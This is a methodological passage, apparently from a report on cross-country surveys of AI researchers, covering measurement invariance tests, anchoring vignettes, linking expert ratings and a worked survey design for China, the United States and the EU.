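
The test relies on a factor model, which treats each answer as the result of an attitude that nobody can observe directly. For each question, or item,

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + noise

Suppose a team asks researchers how worried they are about four possible effects of AI, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and averages the four answers into a score for concern. The model relates each answer to the person's general concern about AI, measured in standard deviations above or below the average researcher in country A. An item's intercept is the average answer of people whose concern equals that country's average. Its loading is how much the answer rises when concern rises by one standard deviation. Noise is everything else that affects the answer, such as a special interest in hacking. If an item has an intercept of 3.4 and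 a loading of 0.8, researchers whose concern is one standard deviation above average will give an average answer of 4.2.

Averaging over a whole country removes the noise:

average answer = intercept + loading × average attitude

With a single question, the team sees only the left side of this equation. If the average answer is 3.4 in country A and 2.6 in country B, researchers in B may be less worried, or they may be equally worried but have a lower intercept because of the translation or because they answer cautiously. Several questions help because each country has only one average attitude but a separate intercept for every question.

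It takes at least four questions to test whether they all measure one thing. With three, a one-factor model has six unknowns (three loadings and three noise variances) to match six figures (three variances and three covariances), so it fits perfectly whatever people answer. With four, it has eight unknowns to match ten figures, which leaves two degrees of freedom for testing the fit.

### What each level of invariance permits

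*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequence of increasingly strict models. The survey team fits each model to the data from all countries at once and checks whether it fits much worse than the one before.

| Level | What must be equal across countries | What the team may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the attitude | Nothing yet |
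| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly concern goes with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average concern |

If an item's loading is 0.8 in country A and 0.4 in country B, a rise in concern moves the answers half as far in B. A study might then find that concern falls much less with seniority in B than in A, even though the two trends are the same. Metric invariance, which requires equal loadings, rules out this error. Saying that researchers in A are more worried on average than those in B requires scalar invariance. A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires equal noise, but few studies test it because comparisons of averages do not depend on it.

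### One bad item

Suppose 300 researchers in each of two countries answer the four questions, and concern about AI is identical in both countries. All four questions have a loading of 0.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Researchers in country B understate their worry about government monitoring by 0.8 points.

| How worried are you that… | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will act against their operators' intentions and cause serious harm? | 3.2 | 3.2 |
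| people will use AI to break into computer networks? | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AI will spread false information? | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| governments will use AI to monitor their citizens? | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Average of the four | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The scale shows a false gap of 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.07, so an analyst who looked only at the averages would call the gap statistically significant.

The scalar model assumes equal intercepts, so it can explain a lower answer in B only by lower concern, which would lower all four answers. Its best fit predicts a drop of nearly 0.2 points on every item, but three items haven't dropped at all and the fourth has dropped much further. The model therefore fits badly, and the mismatch points to the fourth item. The test can't show whether researchers in B misread that item, were afraid to answer it truthfully, or really worry less about monitoring than their general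 concern would suggest.

### How bad a fit is too bad

The oldest measure of fit is the chi-square statistic, which grows with the distance between the model and the data. In this example, requiring equal intercepts raises it by about 170, compared with about 3 from chance alone. But chi-square also grows with sample size, so in a large survey the test will reject a model over trivial differences.

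Most researchers therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. A perfect score is 1. Another common measure is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which adjusts the misfit for the model's complexity. A perfect score is 0. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of no more than about 0.05. To test invariance, they check how much the fit worsens from one level to the next. The usual rule is that the CFI should not fall by more than 0.01 and the RMSEA should not rise by more than 0.015. In the example, the CFI falls from about 1 to 0.86.

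The 0.01 rule comes from two computer simulations in Chen (2007), *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, which compared two groups. It is meant for a total sample of more than 300, split evenly. For smaller, uneven samples, Chen recommended a limit of 0.005. With more than ten countries, some methodologists allow a fall of 0.02 for the metric test, according to *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a stricter limit of 0.002 worked well in their simulations.

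The choice of limit matters for a survey of AI researchers. If researchers in country B understated the fourth item by only 0.2 points, the CFI would fall by about 0.01, right at Chen's limit, and the false gap in the average would be 0.05 points, too small to worry about. The 0.002 limit would usually catch that error, but with 300 people per country it would also reject a perfectly comparable scale about one time in ten by chance. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* argues that no fixed limit works across different models and samples, and offers free software that simulates a team's own design to find a suitable one. A team can run that simulation before it collects data, once it has settled on its items and sample size.

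### When fear lowers every answer

Now suppose researchers in country B are cautious about the whole subject, perhaps because officials have denounced foreign warnings about AI. They understate all four answers by 0.5 points. The averages are 3.3 in A and 2.8 in B, but true concern is still the same in both countries.

The scalar model fits this pattern perfectly, because lower concern would also lower all four answers. It therefore estimates that researchers in B are 0.63 standard deviations less concerned (0.5 divided by the loading of 0.8). The questions pass the test despite a false gap of 0.5 points, which is two and a half times as large as the one the test detected in the first example.

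Unequal loadings would hardly help the test detect a uniform bias. If the loadings ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, a drop of 0.5 on every item would no longer match the pattern that lower concern produces, but the CFI would fall by only about 0.003. The test detects only the part of a bias that differs between items, but the size of the false gap depends on the part they share. The next table shows this for the same four items when researchers in B understate their answers to some of them by 0.8 points.

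| Items understated in country B | False gap in the average | CFI with equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Two | 0.4 | 0.79 |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| Four | 0.8 | 1.00 |

Chen found a similar pattern in simulations. When the affected items all shift in the same direction, the fit first worsens and then improves as more items are affected.

Passing the test is therefore no evidence that respondents were candid, or that their answers were free of response styles that affect every item alike. Wording half of the items as reassurances ("AI systems will stay under human control") can expose a habit of agreeing, as opposite wordings do for a single question. Fear is harder to expose this way, because respondents who are afraid to express worry will reject the items that express it and accept the reassuring ones, just as people with few worries would. A team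 still needs indirect questions to estimate sensitivity bias.

### What to do when the test fails

Leitgöb and colleagues write that survey data rarely support full invariance. The simplest response is to drop the item or country that causes the failure, but this is hard to do with a four-item scale and harder still with only three countries. Statisticians have developed several ways to keep both the item and the country.

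Partial invariance lets the intercepts of the problem items differ between countries and holds the rest equal. In the first example, the model would let the intercept of the government monitoring item differ, estimate average concern from the other three items, and correctly find no gap. Some methodologists think two equal items are enough, while others want at least half of the items to be equal. Simulation results on how well partial invariance works are mixed, though the more recent ones are favourable.

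The alignment method automates the search for items that work differently across countries. It starts from the configural model, which fits best because every country has its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses the countries' average attitudes so that most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across countries and a few are very different. Leitgöb and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the method works if fewer than a fifth of these parameters differ, though it can sometimes work when half do.

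Both methods assume that most items are comparable across countries. Suppose researchers in B understate their concern by 0.8 points on three of the four items and answer only the one about false information candidly. The simplest explanation of the data is that researchers there are less concerned and that the item about false information has an unusually high intercept in B. Partial invariance would free that intercept and report that researchers in B are one standard deviation less concerned. This equals 0.8 points on the answer scale, a larger error than the 0.6 in the raw averages. If researchers understated their concern on two of the four items, "no gap" and "a gap of one standard deviation" would explain the data equally well, and the software's choice between them would be arbitrary.

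Approximate Bayesian invariance allows every loading and intercept to differ a little between countries. The team sets the expected size of these differences in advance, usually by specifying their variance. Researchers first accepted a variance of 0.05, but later simulations suggest that 0.005 to 0.01 is needed to rank countries reliably. A variance of 0.01 means that nearly all differences should be smaller than 0.2. The method works best when there are many small differences that cancel out. A single large one, such as the 0.8 in the first example, violates the assumption that differences are small and can distort the other estimates.

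The factor model treats answers from 1 to 5 as evenly spaced points, but respondents choose among five categories, and in one country nearly everyone may choose the top one or two. A model for ordered answers estimates the level of concern at which people move from one category to the next, and the team tests whether those thresholds are equal across countries. Such models need more data. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reports simulations in which, with a sample of 300, the changes in CFI and RMSEA missed some cases where three items in ten differed greatly between groups. A small survey may therefore pass the test only because it has too few respondents to reveal a difference.

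These methods can give different results. Across 60 countries in the World Values Survey, *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* obtained reasonably precise national averages for support for liberal democracy with alignment, but not with the Bayesian method. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reanalyzed a twelve-item scale of trust in scientists and found that the assumption of equal intercepts failed in every version of the model. It then used alignment, which left between 24 and 56 countries and regions, depending on the criteria for including a country. A ranking of countries can therefore depend on the choice of method and inclusion criteria.

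The statistics also don't show why an item fails. Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026), in *Context Matters*, studied a scale of solidarity with distant people in 21 European Union countries. The problem items were about concern for the living conditions of "Europeans" and "immigrants", and respondents had to decide for themselves who those words meant. Lomazzi and colleagues found that factors such as levels of immigration and closeness to Europe helped to explain why intercepts differed between countries. That analysis needs many countries, so a team with three has to rely on interviews and written probes to learn, for example, which "government" respondents had in mind.

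### The test of the electoral integrity survey

Castanho Silva and Littvay (2019), in *Comparative Research is Harder Than We Thought*, tested whether experts in different world regions read survey questions the same way. They used the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity survey, in which specialists have judged since 2013 whether national elections were free and fair. Its 49 questions are answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and cover eleven dimensions, such as voter registration, campaign finance and the vote count. Every region had at least 100 experts except North Africa, which had 41.

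Castanho Silva and Littvay compared the experts by continent and by nine smaller regions. None of the eleven dimensions came close to scalar invariance, so average scores on them were not comparable across regions. Only three did well on the metric test: district boundaries, voter registration and electoral authorities. Castanho Silva and Littvay found these failures even after correcting the answers with the survey's anchoring vignettes, which are fixed cases that everyone rates.

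Alignment showed less severe problems because it tolerates small differences, and a few items caused much of the trouble. All the voter registration items worked well across regions, but differences on other items could be large. On a question about fraudulent votes, experts on Africa gave ratings 0.42 standard deviations lower than other experts would have given an election of the same overall quality. Western Europe had the most problem items of any region.

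Part of this pattern may come from the elections rather than the experts. Specialists on Africa and on Western Europe rated different elections, and two elections with the same overall quality can have different weaknesses. If fraud is a bigger part of the problem in one region, the intercepts will differ even if all the experts understand the question the same way. Castanho Silva and Littvay interpret the pattern as a difference in how experts answer, but the data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

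Either way, more respondents would not have helped, because experts on a region tend to shift in the same direction. The study recommends asking several questions per concept and testing them first on people who resemble the experts, such as graduate students from many countries. For a survey of AI researchers, international doctoral students in AI could be a good test group.

### Do comparisons need invariance at all?

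Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that a failed test need not stop a comparison, partly because much of the failure comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If the average answer on a scale from 1 to 5 is 3, the variance can be as high as 4. If the average is 4.8, the variance cannot exceed 0.76, because nearly everyone has chosen 5. The items then have little room to vary together, so the loadings will look weak in that country even if people there understand the questions as others do. This could easily happen with trust in government, which over 90% of Chinese respondents express in some surveys. Welzel and colleagues also found that their own scale of values predicted other variables as theory expects despite failing the test, and they conclude that the failure has no practical consequences.

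Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, make three objections to Welzel and colleagues' argument. The first is that Welzel and colleagues haven't justified treating their scale as formative, meaning that the items add up to the concept and needn't be correlated, as income and education add up to social status. The factor model instead assumes that an attitude causes the answers, so the items should be correlated. The second objection is that models for ordered answers already deal with answers that pile up at the end of a scale. The third is that checking whether a scale predicts other variables in each country assumes that the scores are comparable.

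Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agree that researchers can misuse the tests but show with simulations and real data that a biased scale can still have the expected relationships with other variables. In the second example above, if fear lowers everyone's answers in country B by 0.5 points, older researchers there will still differ from younger ones by the right amount, and only the comparison of countries will be wrong. In a reply, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel and colleagues argue that scales fail the tests because countries' averages differ, so a failure doesn't show anything about how people understand the questions.

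Meuleman and colleagues have the better case for a survey meant to compare averages, because Welzel's evidence is mainly about relationships. But the point about formative scales applies to AI. A researcher can be very worried about false information and unconcerned about extinction, so a total worry score may combine separate opinions that don't reflect a single attitude. In that case, the factor model is the wrong test, and the team should compare countries item by item.

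Some psychometricians reject both the requirement and the remedies. They argue that when items give different gaps between two countries, analysts cannot tell from the data which items are right. Partial invariance and alignment assume that most items are right, the Bayesian method assumes small differences in all directions, and the choice among them depends on the analyst's beliefs. Dropping an item also changes the concept being measured. If researchers in country B really worry less about government monitoring, a scale without that item hides a real difference. With three or more countries, partial invariance may compare each pair using different items. These critics would keep all the items, weight them equally, and treat the variation in results across items as a further source of uncertainty.

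In the first example, the gaps on the four items are 0, 0, 0 and −0.8. Their average is −0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.4, so the proposal adds an error of 0.4/√4 = 0.2. Combined with the sampling error of 0.07, this gives a standard error of 0.21, which is too large to conclude that the countries differ. When fear affects every item, all four gaps are −0.5, so the proposal adds no error and the false gap looks as certain as before.

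The method handles one bad item without anyone having to decide which item is bad, but like the others it can't detect a bias that all the items share. For a survey of AI researchers, a sensible minimum is to report the gap between countries on each item and the uncertainty that comes from those gaps differing. The invariance test can help spot items that need a closer look. Whether to drop the monitoring item depends on evidence from outside the scale. If a crosswise estimate also shows less worry about monitoring in country B, the difference is more likely to be real and the item should stay.

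### Scales of attitudes to AI

Several recent studies have tested scales of attitudes to AI among the public or students, but few have tested them across the countries relevant to this report. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested a scale of support for military AI in nine countries. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.002, but requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it by 0.015 when the study treated all the items as measuring one attitude. The scale can therefore be used to compare what correlates with support for military AI in each country, which was the study's main purpose, but average scores should be compared cautiously between countries.

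*Conditional Values* (2026) compared attitudes to AI in 24 samples. Its results hardly changed when it used only the measures with enough answers in every country (a correlation of 0.994 with the original results). Using only the 16 samples whose fieldwork began in 2024 gave a correlation of 0.935. The paper acknowledges that these checks do not show that its questions work the same way in every language.

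Other studies validate a translation within one country. *GAAIS-J* (Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito, 2025) tested a Japanese version of a widely used scale on 3,689 people and removed one item because its loading was low. Anyone who compares Japan with another country has to drop that item there too. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese version of another scale on 920 undergraduates and compared men with women, and students of different subjects with each other. This is useful groundwork, but it is not evidence that a Chinese score means the same as a German one.

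As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an invariance test of AI researchers' risk attitudes across countries. Most surveys of these researchers can't be tested this way because they ask only one question about each attitude. ESPAI asks one question about extinction and one about the pace of progress, and the UCL survey asks one about the balance of benefits and risks. If a survey with several questions per attitude failed the test, that would at least show that its results may not be comparable across countries, which a single question can't show.

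ESPAI's ratings of eleven scenarios are the main exception. A statistician could use the published answers to check whether the ratings measure one attitude or several, and whether the intercepts are equal for researchers educated in Asia, Europe and North America. An unusually low intercept for the item on authoritarian rulers among those educated in Asia would suggest either caution in answering or a different view of governments. But the intercept for the whole Asian group could look normal even if the one for researchers educated in China did not.

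## Anchoring vignettes and experts who rate several countries

Anchoring vignettes can reveal that researchers in one country use the whole answer scale more strictly than those in another, which an invariance test cannot do. The vignettes are short descriptions of fixed cases, which all respondents rate on the same scale they use for their own position. Because everyone rates the same cases, a difference between two countries' ratings suggests that their respondents use the scale differently.

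### Political influence in China and Mexico

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced anchoring vignettes with a question about how much say people had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. The five answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The June 2002 survey covered 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election, yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say.

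The same people also rated how much say five fictional characters had in getting clean drinking water, which all five lacked. Alison, at the top of the range, backs an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks set to win. Moses, at the bottom, cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". The Chinese respondents applied a lower standard for every level of say, and 40% of them rated their own say below that of Moses. In a statistical model that allowed for age, sex and education, the Chinese were 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans on the raw answers, but 0.36 below them after the vignettes were used to correct for differing standards.

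The result is less secure than it looks, because respondents had trouble telling the characters apart. Lin and Lee (2023) reanalyzed the data in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures* and found that only 35% of respondents put all five characters in the right order, even when ties counted as correct. By the model's estimates, the most and least powerful characters were 0.66 units apart, which is less than the typical random error of 0.79 in one person's rating of one character. Random errors average out over hundreds of people, so the comparison of countries can still hold despite them, but it would not if the Chinese and Mexican respondents had understood the stories differently.

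### Three vignettes about AI accidents

For AI researchers, a team could ask, "How serious will the worst accident caused by an AI system in the next ten years be?" Respondents answer from 0 (not serious at all) to 10 (extremely serious). They then rate three accidents on the same scale, in random order:

1. An AI system that runs a country's electricity network stops obeying its operators. They regain control after ten minutes, and nobody is hurt.
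2. An AI system that runs a country's electricity network stops obeying its operators. They regain control after two days, and 20 people die.
3. An AI system that runs a country's electricity network stops obeying its operators. They regain control after three months, and 50,000 people die.

The vignettes differ only in the length of the failure and the number of deaths. If one vignette were about hacking and another about an escaped AI system, a respondent could reasonably rank them by something other than harm.

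The question asks about an expected accident instead of "How worried are you?" because researchers who are more worried about AI may also find every AI accident more serious. The correction would then remove some of the worry that the team wants to measure. Researchers' forecasts are easier to separate from their standards for what counts as serious. Questions that ask for a percentage don't need these vignettes, because 5% is the same number everywhere.

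Suppose two researchers both expect an accident that they rate 6.

| | Researcher in country A | Researcher in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, nobody hurt | 1 | 3 |
| Two days, 20 deaths | 4 | 7 |
| Three months, 50,000 deaths | 8 | 10 |
| Worst accident expected | 6 | 6 |
| Recoded answer | 5 | 3 |

The recoding replaces each researcher's 6 with its position among that person's own vignette ratings. An answer below the mildest accident becomes 1, one equal to it becomes 2, one between the mildest and the middle accident becomes 3, and so on up to 7 for an answer above the most severe. Although both researchers answered 6, the one in A expects something worse than the two-day failure and gets a 5, while the one in B expects something milder than that failure and gets a 3.

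Ties and reversals make the recoding ambiguous. If someone rates the first two accidents 6 and their own forecast 6, the recoded answer could be anything from 2 to 4. A team can drop such people, spread them evenly over the possible values, or estimate the most likely value with the statistical model that King and Wand proposed in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (2007). A scale of 0 to 10 produces fewer ties than one of 1 to 5. Vignettes help only if they fall near respondents' own answers. Many researchers who expect human extinction would rate both their own forecast and the third accident 10, so a team studying them needs a more severe fourth case.

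### How the two assumptions could fail

The correction assumes response consistency, meaning that people judge the vignettes by the same standard they use for their own answer. Fear of the authorities can break this assumption, because a fictional accident is safer to talk about than one's own forecast. Vignettes correct for differences in how people use the scale, but not for people hiding their views. For example, if the researcher in A expects a 6 but cautiously writes 3, the recoded answer falls from 5 to 3.

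A vignette that features a government can cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the middle vignette said that the government of country B ran the failed system, and the researcher in B rated the accident 5 instead of 7 out of reluctance to criticise the government. The forecast of 6 would then be above the middle accident, so the recoded answer would rise from 3 to 5 and the researcher would look more pessimistic about AI than they are.

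The method also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone sees the same level of severity in each story, apart from random error. Naming a company would threaten this, because someone who thinks that OpenAI or Alibaba covers up its failures may assume that more people died than the number given, while a respondent who has never worked with the company will accept that number. Even neutral details can mislead. When King and colleagues tested health questions about a person who can run 20 km, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar or even mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km. Vignettes therefore need the same translation checks and interviews as any other question.

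### Tests against eye charts, schools and clinics

The best test compares the corrected answers with an objective measurement, which doesn't exist for opinions about AI. King and colleagues ran this test on eyesight. They asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and gave an eye chart test to a randomly chosen half. The Chinese respondents did clearly worse on the chart. The raw answers showed no difference between the countries, but the corrected answers showed the Chinese respondents 0.46 standard deviations worse off, in line with the chart.

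A much larger test in schools gave more ambiguous results. *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) used data on 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions from the 2012 round of PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds. Students rated how supportive their mathematics teacher was and how well the teacher managed the class, and rated three fictional teachers on the same traits. Answers recoded using these vignettes came closer to passing invariance tests than the raw answers did. Recoding also greatly changed the ranking of countries. Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia had the most supportive teachers according to the raw answers, and Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Taiwan did after recoding with two of the three vignettes.

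He and colleagues see the change as a correction for Asian students' modesty, but poor vignettes could also have caused it. The stories about support described how often a teacher set homework and whether students got the answers back before examinations, though the support questions hardly dealt with homework. Students in a school system that emphasizes homework may have read the stories differently, which would violate vignette equivalence. The share of students who ranked the teachers' supportiveness in the wrong order ranged from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania, and those students had lower mathematics scores on average. He and colleagues conclude that vignettes are "not a cure-all".

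Vignettes also helped in a survey of refugees in Germany. Menold, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Cross-Cultural Comparability Bias Obtained with Measurement Invariance Analysis*, asked 183 refugees in English and 121 in Arabic how the health system had treated them. The raw answers failed every level of the invariance test. After recoding with the vignettes, the test no longer rejected any level, though a sample of about 300 may be too small to show a remaining difference. A full set of five vignettes for each of the seven questions would have added 35 items to the questionnaire. A team surveying busy researchers has room for vignettes on one or two scales at most. It can save time by showing them to a random subset, because the statistical version of the method does not need everyone to rate them.

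In other cases the correction changes little. Lin and Lee asked about 18,000 people in nine European countries to place themselves and three fictional parties on a left–right scale. Differences between countries accounted for 11% of the variation in average vignette ratings, compared with 90% in the data from China and Mexico. Most countries kept roughly the same rank after the correction, but Poland fell from second most right-wing to sixth or seventh. The content of the vignettes seems to matter, because Gere, Kollár and Stefkovics (2025), in *Who's left, who's right?*, used vignettes about cultural issues in 30 European countries and found significant differences in how people read the scale.

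### How political scientists link experts on different countries

Surveys of country experts face a harder version of the problem, because an expert on France and an expert on Chile usually rate different things. Unless both have rated something in common, researchers cannot tell whether the ratings differ because the countries differ or because the experts apply different standards.

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists place their country's political parties on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), uses vignettes as that link. *Anchoring the Experts* reports that the first attempt, in Europe in 2010, found little difference between countries. *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 434 parties in 48 countries, rated by 666 experts. Every expert also placed three invented parties.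 One wants high taxes and redistribution, one wants small government, and one supports welfare policies within a market economy. Only eight of the 682 experts who placed any of them got the order wrong, which suggests that AI researchers could also order a well-written set correctly.

The model gives each expert a shift and a stretch:

expert's placement = shift + stretch × true position + error

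An expert with a negative shift places every party too far left, and one with a stretch above 1 exaggerates the distances between parties. On the model's scale, an expert with a shift of −0.14 and a stretch of 1 would put a party whose true position is 0.50 at 0.36. The vignettes let the model estimate each expert's shift and stretch, because a vignette's true position is the same for every expert.

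North American experts had an average shift of −0.14 and Latin American experts one of +0.09. These biases are small compared with the standard deviation of the parties' positions, which is 0.81, and the raw and corrected positions correlate at 0.992. De la Cerda and colleagues conclude that the scale works well across contexts, but they advise caution when comparing parties from different regions.

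The correlation is less reassuring for a survey of AI researchers. It is high mainly because the parties differ so much, whereas a survey team would be comparing national averages, which change directly when one country's respondents apply a different standard. The difference between the two American regions is 0.23 units, or 28% of a standard deviation. With 300 respondents per country, a survey can reliably detect gaps as small as about 23% of a standard deviation. If researchers' standards differed by as much as these experts' did, a survey would probably report a national difference that did not exist.

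The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) rates political institutions in nearly every country and aims for five experts per country and question. Its experts choose from labelled categories, such as whether the authorities respect freedom from political killings "somewhat", "mostly" or "fully". *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives each expert personal thresholds for these categories. Suppose a country's true level is 1.0. An expert whose threshold for "mostly" is 0.8 will choose that category, and one whose threshold is 1.2 will choose "somewhat", even though both see the same facts. The model also allows some experts to make larger random errors than others.

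Experts on the same country rate the same years, so the model can easily compare their thresholds. Comparing experts on different countries requires links, and V-Dem has three kinds:

- **Bridge coders** rate a second country over many years. According to V-Dem, about 600 experts (12%) do so, covering 2.5 countries each on average.
- **Lateral coders** rated several countries at a single date, usually 1 January 2012. About 350 experts did this, for an average of 5.5 countries.
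- **Vignettes** describe imaginary countries without a name or year, so any expert can rate them. Since 2016 experts have rated vignettes for a random selection of the questions they answer, and V-Dem rewrites the ones that experts put in inconsistent orders.

Links can introduce bias. Some lateral coders rated countries quite differently from those countries' long-term experts, which made the scores jump in the year the lateral coders covered. V-Dem now uses lateral coders' answers only to estimate thresholds. Too few links also cause problems. In early versions of the model, the scores of some northern European countries drifted towards the world average even though their experts had given them top marks. V-Dem now starts from the experts' average ratings and moves away from them only where the data justify it. Where links are scarce, the corrected score therefore stays close to the raw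 one, so agreement between the two isn't evidence that the raw score was comparable across countries.

### Who could link AI researchers

Vignettes are the simplest way to link AI researchers' answers across countries, since everyone can rate them. People who have worked in two countries could be a second link, but mainly for questions about the countries themselves, such as how strictly each government checks AI systems. Each person's own attitude to risk is only one opinion and doesn't show what their former colleagues think.

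Suppose researchers in China rate their government's checks at 7.0 out of 10 on average and researchers in the United States rate theirs at 5.0, a gap of 2.0 points. A team then finds 40 people who have worked in both countries, and they rate China at 6.0 and the United States at 5.5, a gap of 0.5. If the difference between each person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the 0.5 gap is about 0.3. The other 1.5 points could come from different standards in the two countries, or from researchers in China overstating their ratings to avoid criticising their government.

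The 40 people may also be unusual. Researchers who left China may have been less satisfied with it than those who stayed, and those who went back may have been more satisfied. A team should therefore recruit people who moved in each direction and report the gap each group sees separately. If those who moved from China to America see no gap and those who moved the other way see a gap of 1.5 points, the team should publish that range, because averaging the two would hide a selection effect.

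Surveying the same people before and after they move would be more informative. Comparing each person's two answers cancels out their stable traits, including those that made them want to leave. If the answers differ, the new workplace could have changed the person's opinion, their standards or their willingness to speak, but having them rate the vignettes both times would show whether their standards had changed. Few researchers move between China and the West each year, so the study would take several years, and the team should publish only combined results to keep participants anonymous.

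## A worked design for a survey in China, the United States and the European Union

Suppose a team can pay for 300 completed answers from AI researchers working in each of China, the United States and the European Union. That sample is too small for list experiments, which would miss gaps between countries smaller than about 42 percentage points, and few busy researchers will rate vignettes for more than one question. The team therefore has to choose one main result, here the difference between China and the United States in the share of researchers who are very or extremely worried that AI systems will act against their operators' intentions and cause serious harm.

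The EU counts as one place in this design, because even a large member state might supply only 70 of the 300 answers.

### Eight stages and their decision rules

| Stage | What the team does | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | In each place, 40 researchers answer the draft questions. Another 40 say who might see an answer, what that person would prefer and what might follow. Chinese researchers abroad stand in for those in China. | If at least 7 of the second 40 think all four conditions for sensitivity bias hold, treat the question as sensitive there. |
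| Sensitivity table | The team writes down the expected direction of bias for each question and place. | Use the crosswise model for the most sensitive question. Drop a question if a leaked answer could harm someone, or if most respondents cannot know the answer. |
| Translation | Two translators, a reviewer and an adjudicator write the Chinese version. The team interviews ten people per language and gives 150 bilingual researchers abroad one language at random. | Rewrite a question if two interviewees misread it, or if the two language groups differ by more than twice the standard error. |
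| Sample | The team invites authors from the same conferences and years, in random batches of 1,000 per place. | Add batches until 300 people finish. Publish no comparison for a place with fewer than 150. |
| Main questionnaire | The team registers its plan, applies for Chinese approval, and then surveys all three places in the same three weeks. | If the Chinese authorities remove a question, leave the Chinese figure blank. |
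| Checks | The team looks for careless and machine-written answers and pays 100 non-respondents per place to answer three questions. | Report the main result with and without suspect answers. If the sign of the gap changes, claim nothing. |
| Analysis | The team weights the answers, tests comparability and calculates a range for each gap. | Claim a difference only if the whole range, including chance error, lies on one side of zero. |
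| Release | The team publishes a coarse file and deposits the detailed one in an archive. | Merge background categories until every combination covers at least five people. |

The pilot threshold is based on the point at which the crosswise model starts to beat a direct question, which is when the direct question's bias differs between countries by about 7 points. If 40% of researchers hold a view, 7 in 40 of them have to hide it to cause a bias that large. The threshold is cautious because some people who meet all four conditions will still answer honestly. With 40 people, a question that is sensitive for only 10% of researchers will still reach the threshold about one time in ten, and a question that is sensitive for 30% will fall short about one time in forty.

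To get 300 answers in each place, the team would need to invite about 2,100 people at ESPAI's response rate of 14.4%, or about 5,700 at the UCL survey's 5.3%. Every batch should get the same reminders and time to reply, even after the 300th answer arrives, because closing early would favour people who reply quickly. Grace and colleagues gave most of their invitees nine days and four reminders. The survey dates should avoid the Chinese New Year, China's National Day week in early October and the European holidays in August.

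Chinese approval can take 30 working days, so the team has to hold the American and European surveys until it is granted. Otherwise a political event between the launches could create a gap between the countries' answers. Under the National Bureau of Statistics measures, the Chinese partner must keep a file on its foreign-related surveys, and officials can fine it for refusing an inspection or withholding materials. The team should therefore assume that officials can read anything the partner holds. The partner should draw the single-use survey links from a shuffled list and keep no record of who received which.

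### Which questions survive

Suppose the pilot finds roughly what the four conditions predict.

| Question | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment | Direct | Officials and scientists in China discuss it openly |
| Whether all countries together should develop AI faster, slower or at the current speed | Direct | The wording avoids the terms of the American proposal |
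| Worry about four effects of AI: systems acting against their operators, hacking, false information, and governments monitoring citizens | Direct | The last item names no particular government |
| Trust in large AI companies to put safety first | Direct | Academics and company staff can both answer |
| Whether weapons should choose targets without a human decision | Direct | It concerns all armies, and China officially calls for restraint |
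| "I doubt that my government can regulate AI well" | Crosswise model | Chinese researchers probably overstate their trust |
| Worry about surveillance by one's own government | Dropped as unsafe | A second crosswise answer would expose too much |
| Whether one's own armed forces should use AI in weapons | Dropped as unsafe | Some respondents work on defence projects |
| Whether one's own employer is careless about safety | Dropped as unanswerable | It hardly applies to academics, and contracts may bind company staff |

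*Beyond Killer Robots* set a precedent for the weapons question by asking 1,000 members of the public in China about lethal autonomous weapons and about their trust in major powers. Approval for one survey doesn't guarantee approval for another, and AI researchers may know secrets that the public doesn't. Chinese rules prohibit surveys that probe for state secrets, which is another reason to avoid asking about the respondent's own army.

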